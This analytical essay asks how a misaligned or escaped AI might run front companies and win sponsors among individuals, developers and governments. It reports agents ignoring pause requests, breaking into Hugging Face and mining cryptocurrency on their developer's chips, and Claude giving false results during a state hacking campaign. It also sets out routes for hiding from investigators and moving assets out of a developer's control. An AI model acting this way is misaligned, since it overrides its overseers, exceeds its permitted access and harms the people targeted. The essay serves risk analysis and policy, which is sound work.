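Arbel and colleagues ask whether a home assistant that started seventeen copies of itself is one agent, because the copies began as identical, or eighteen, because each has its own task and memory. The answer affects both liability and how well a front run by such copies could keep its secret. A single agent has nobody to betray it, but separate agents could quarrel and one might expose the rest.

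The July agents did quarrel. According to OpenAI, "The swarm was not a perfectly coherent intelligence." Some blocked others' work and ignored requests to pause. One proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when none did. Another wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the other agents on their shared board. It dropped the idea after a second agent objected that this would manipulate a real person. But agents on the same board were breaking into Hugging Face at the time.

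Sharing weights didn't guarantee that the agents would agree, and agents with different weights could still cooperate. About 95% ran on the same unreleased research model, yet they disagreed about what was acceptable and what to do next. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and joined in too. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents for these tests, but only about 1,200 appeared on the board. Their common purpose is better explained by their having the same problem. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

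In a front company, the copies would have different jobs, which could conflict. The copy doing the accounts would want them to balance, while the one looking for customers might promise things the accounts couldn't support. Human departments have the same conflict, and a manager can settle it. A deeper aim acquired in training might also hold the copies together, if it concerned the world in general, such as wanting AI systems to gain power. If each copy wanted its own survival, the copies would compete for the same computing budget. The agents who volunteered for ruinous experiments suggest that copies can put the group first, but several of them reasoned that their own task was already lost, so they gave up little by volunteering.

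Copies that trust one another also need to know who sent each message. An officer can recognise a colleague's face or voice, but anyone who could write to the message board could post under any name. On 13 July one agent accidentally posted as another and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of that day, at least 19 had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, a tiny share of the total. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

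An outsider might exploit that trust. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently question goals they received from each other. One agent had paused because it doubted that the attack was authorised, and another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Investigators or rivals who got into the channel a front's agents use could give their own orders, and if they used the same model, their messages would read exactly like another agent's.

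## Could an AI borrow what it lacks from people, companies or states?

Copies of an AI can divide up a front company's desk work, but none of them can sign a lease. An AI acting alone has to hire someone to sign or trick someone into it. It might do better with a sponsor who lets it use their name, money or legal standing. The sponsor could be a private person, the AI's developer or a government.

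### One willing person

An adult with a passport and a bank account can register a company, pass an identity check honestly and sign whatever needs a signature. Such a person could give an AI system a substitute for a state's official documents and, on a small scale, for its human officers, but most people could offer no legal protection and little money.

Paid helpers want wages, whereas a sponsor wants the AI to succeed or expects a share of its gains. A comment on *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional forecast, suggests that some escaped AIs might build "powerbases of humans", and compares this to the movement for AI rights. The comparison is loose because AI rights campaigners work openly, but a few of them might want to help an AI that asked.

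Some people release agents without being asked. Pearson calls an agent "untethered" when nobody can usefully trace its actions to a person or institution that the law could hold responsible. Platforms already let people create agents that keep no activity logs, have no off switch, hold cryptocurrency and copy themselves when somebody tries to stop them. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) discusses similar agents, which run on decentralised infrastructure, own assets and trade without human intervention.

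Other agents could become untethered by accident, for example if the only person supervising one died. An agent might also work behind a shell company whose owner appears in the register. Anybody could find the company, but suing it would achieve little if it had no money. Pearson says such a company provides "no true defendant".

Anyone can run an OpenClaw agent on their own computer, and the file that shapes its character begins by default with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone". According to Pearson, thousands of people have run these agents with much the same settings. If one of the agents did serious harm, its owner would have been no more careless than the others, so a court might hesitate to blame that owner alone.

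An agent released on purpose fits awkwardly into the definition of an AI-run front, because the person who set it up agreed to let it go. If that person also chose its aim, any front it creates is theirs. The front is the AI's only if the AI pursues something that person did not choose. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that one individual releasing a capable agent without safeguards would be enough for humans to lose control. Its example is ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody had instructed to cause harm, though it concedes that such demonstrations had been "impotent". Any front ChaosGPT created would have belonged to the person who instructed it, and it is too old to be good evidence of what an agent released in late 2026 could do.

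A rich sponsor could supply much more. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, a forum post, argues that an escaped AI has to hide, improve itself and gather resources, and that these tasks conflict. For instance, a large training run would make a hidden AI easier to notice. According to the post, an AI that teamed up with a power-hungry billionaire would probably have an advantage, presumably because a billionaire can buy chips and hire engineers without hiding. Such a sponsor could also pay for lawyers and cover losses for years. In return, the AI would have to share power, and the two might disagree about how much. No known case supports the argument, but a sponsor like this could replace most of what a state provides.

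### A developer that doesn't know

An AI's developer already gives it more than most willing helpers could. The developer pays for the computers, employs the people who maintain them, signs the contracts and answers to the authorities. An agent working inside the company doesn't need a false identity, because the company gave it accounts and permissions. The developer wants useful work in return, and will keep paying as long as the agent seems to be doing it.

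The developer is a less reliable source of patience because it replaces its models every year or two, and it cannot offer diplomatic protection. If an agent caused trouble, the developer's lawyers would defend the company but would have no reason to defend the agent.

In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR thought some AI agents were capable of starting a small unauthorised deployment, but concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

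An agent that can already use its developer's computers has less need for a front company than an agent that has escaped. It would use one mainly to hold assets the developer could not take back, such as money in an outside account or hardware in another building. Acquiring those assets would also be the riskiest step, because the agent would have to move something of value out of the developer's company, which keeps accounts. Alibaba's ROME agent mined cryptocurrency on its developer's own chips but never reached that step.

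### A government as host

A government could supply all five advantages. It could issue genuine papers to the people acting for the AI, post some of them abroad as diplomats, pay for the computers and wait for results.

In the speculative essay *The Fugitive Model*, Global Drafts imagines countries becoming "compute havens" that attract investment by letting AI agents hold property and sign contracts. Once an AI had a legal home in such a country, shutting it down from abroad could cause a diplomatic incident. Global Drafts acknowledges that no state has done this.

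Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* notes that competition between governments gives more bargaining power to companies that can move easily, although headquarters, managers and shareholders still tie them to particular places. An AI would have fewer of these ties, so it could bargain harder. But a host government could also want something from an AI that it would not expect from an ordinary investor, such as help with hacking or weapons research.

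Argentina has come closest to publicly inviting AI-run businesses. President Milei said "We are open for business" when he announced a bill for what he called non-human corporations. The bill would still require a human administrator to oversee each company, according to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*. The company would be liable for damage its AI caused. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, adds that a human promoter would have unlimited liability, which is much harsher than Delaware's draft, under which an AI company's member would be protected.

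The president's office told CNA that no company had yet committed investment in connection with the bill. Abel (2026), in *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA*, suspected in October that the bill had more to do with some politicians' and billionaires' fascination with technology than with real business prospects. Whatever its commercial value, the bill would offer little to an AI in hiding, because a named human would have to answer for the company.

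Letting AIs operate legally might make secret sponsors less attractive to them. Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI that could earn and spend money lawfully would have more to lose by going rogue, and that other AI-run companies would want to stop rogue AIs that threatened their trade. This would work on an AI that could use money to pursue its goals within the law. An AI that wanted something no government would permit would still need a secret sponsor.

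The AI might not trust its host either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a paper on how writing about AI affects the models that learn from it, includes a fictional lecture in which an AI turns down a foreign government's offer of resources because it fears the government would coerce it or manipulate its goals. The lecture is no evidence of what a real model would choose, but the fear is reasonable. A misaligned AI seeks a host to help it pursue its goals, and a host with access to its weights could retrain it to pursue different ones.

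Spies might also take an AI back to their own country without knowing that it intended them to. In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, a fictional account by the AI safety researcher Clymer, an AI gives itself to spies. Clymer calls the story his "worst nightmare" and says it is not a prediction.

### China's use of Claude

In the best-documented case involving both a state and an AI, the state used the AI. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

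Human operators chose the targets. Claude then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as searching a network for weaknesses and sorting the stolen data. In one sequence Claude worked for one to four hours, then an operator spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic counted perhaps four to six such decisions in each campaign. People decided when to move from searching to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take.

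Claude did a large share of the work but was not in charge. Someone who sets the aim and can stop the work needs only a few minutes a day to direct it. The CIA, for example, wrote very little of Crypto AG's correspondence but still decided the company's purpose.

Claude was closer to the unwitting employee of a front. The operators said they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and wanted to test defences, and they split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Claude was also unreliable. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check what it told them.

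Anthropic is the only source for most of this, and the percentages are its own estimates. The company also cut the operation off, mapping the campaign over ten days and banning the accounts it found. The state directing the AI therefore still depended on a foreign company for access to it. A state running a stolen copy on its own machines would not.

### How could an outsider tell who is in charge?

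The organisations that GTG-1002 attacked could have noticed requests arriving faster than any person could send them, and inferred that software was doing the work. They could not have told from the speed whether a human had chosen the target, but Anthropic could establish this because the attackers were using its service.

Even someone who can study an AI model may not be able to tell from its behaviour whether a foreign state is behind it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that a model an adversary has tampered with may behave much like one that became misaligned in training. An investigator who found either kind of model diverting a company's money would still not know whether a foreign intelligence service had arranged it.

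In AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the head of an AI company secretly has its models trained to serve him, and he ends up controlling the government. An AI that was only exploiting this sponsor, and planned to turn on him later, would look "basically identical from the outside". Even he could not check, because the scenario assumes that nobody can reliably inspect an AI's goals. AI Futures Project hopes this uncertainty might deter anyone tempted to try the same thing.

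Outsiders have had trouble even telling whose agents they are looking at. After researchers documented the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board, volunteers began searching for other places where agents had gathered. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that one of them, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it look for the odd names and repeated phrases that the wiki's agents used. His group says it has traced likely activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds are small, and much of the material is unconfirmed. The volunteers could read the posts but usually could not tell which company's agents had written them.

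Disagreements between an AI and its sponsor would reveal more about who controls the company than their cooperation would. While both want the company to make money, its accounts will look the same whoever is in control. If the company rents more computers but leaves the sponsor's salary unpaid, the AI is probably in control. Investigators could also ask the sponsor to explain particular purchases or to stop the company trading for a week. A sponsor who could do neither would look more like a nominee than an owner. These tests require access to the company's books and the sponsor's cooperation, so a customer or supplier could not run them.

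### Would a strong sponsor stay a sponsor?

A sponsor strong enough to protect an AI could also take it over. A government that housed the AI's computers could copy its weights, study them and retrain the copy to follow orders. It could also hand the AI to another country as part of a deal, as governments trade captured spies. If the AI ran a front company from that government's data centre, the company could soon become an ordinary state front, with government officers choosing its aims.

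A private helper could not retrain an AI so easily, but could take the money or report the AI to the police. The AI could not sue to get the money back, because the account would belong to the helper. An AI therefore faces a trade-off, since a sponsor too weak to control it can provide little more than a name and an account.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that deals between people tend to last when neither side could be sure of winning a fight, and that this balance may not exist between people and sufficiently intelligent AIs. The paper's concern is an AI that becomes too strong for humans to bargain with. Early on, however, a government that held the hardware would be the stronger side, and it would have every reason to use that advantage before the AI grew stronger.

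One reply is that a sponsor cannot seize or report something it doesn't know about. Developers and their customers may already be in this position. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, recommend that government agencies treat the AI models they use as insider risks, as they would an employee who might abuse access to secrets. An agency that doesn't suspect an AI of having hidden aims can hardly exploit them.

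Sponsors who don't know about the AI's plans will provide only what they would give to any useful software. A developer will pay for computing and an employer will grant access to its accounts, but neither will lie to a bank on the AI's behalf or get its helpers out of prison. The AI would have the resources of a state or company but not the protection, and it would lose the resources too once somebody worked out what it was doing.

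A sponsor who finds out late might still keep quiet. A person who had signed false statements for a year would have to confess to a crime to report the AI, and Christina Chapman kept working for the North Koreans even though she knew she could go to prison. A government that discovered it had sheltered an AI responsible for attacks abroad might prefer to shut it down in secret. Other countries would then not learn of the front from its sponsor, and any companies the AI had set up elsewhere could still be operating.
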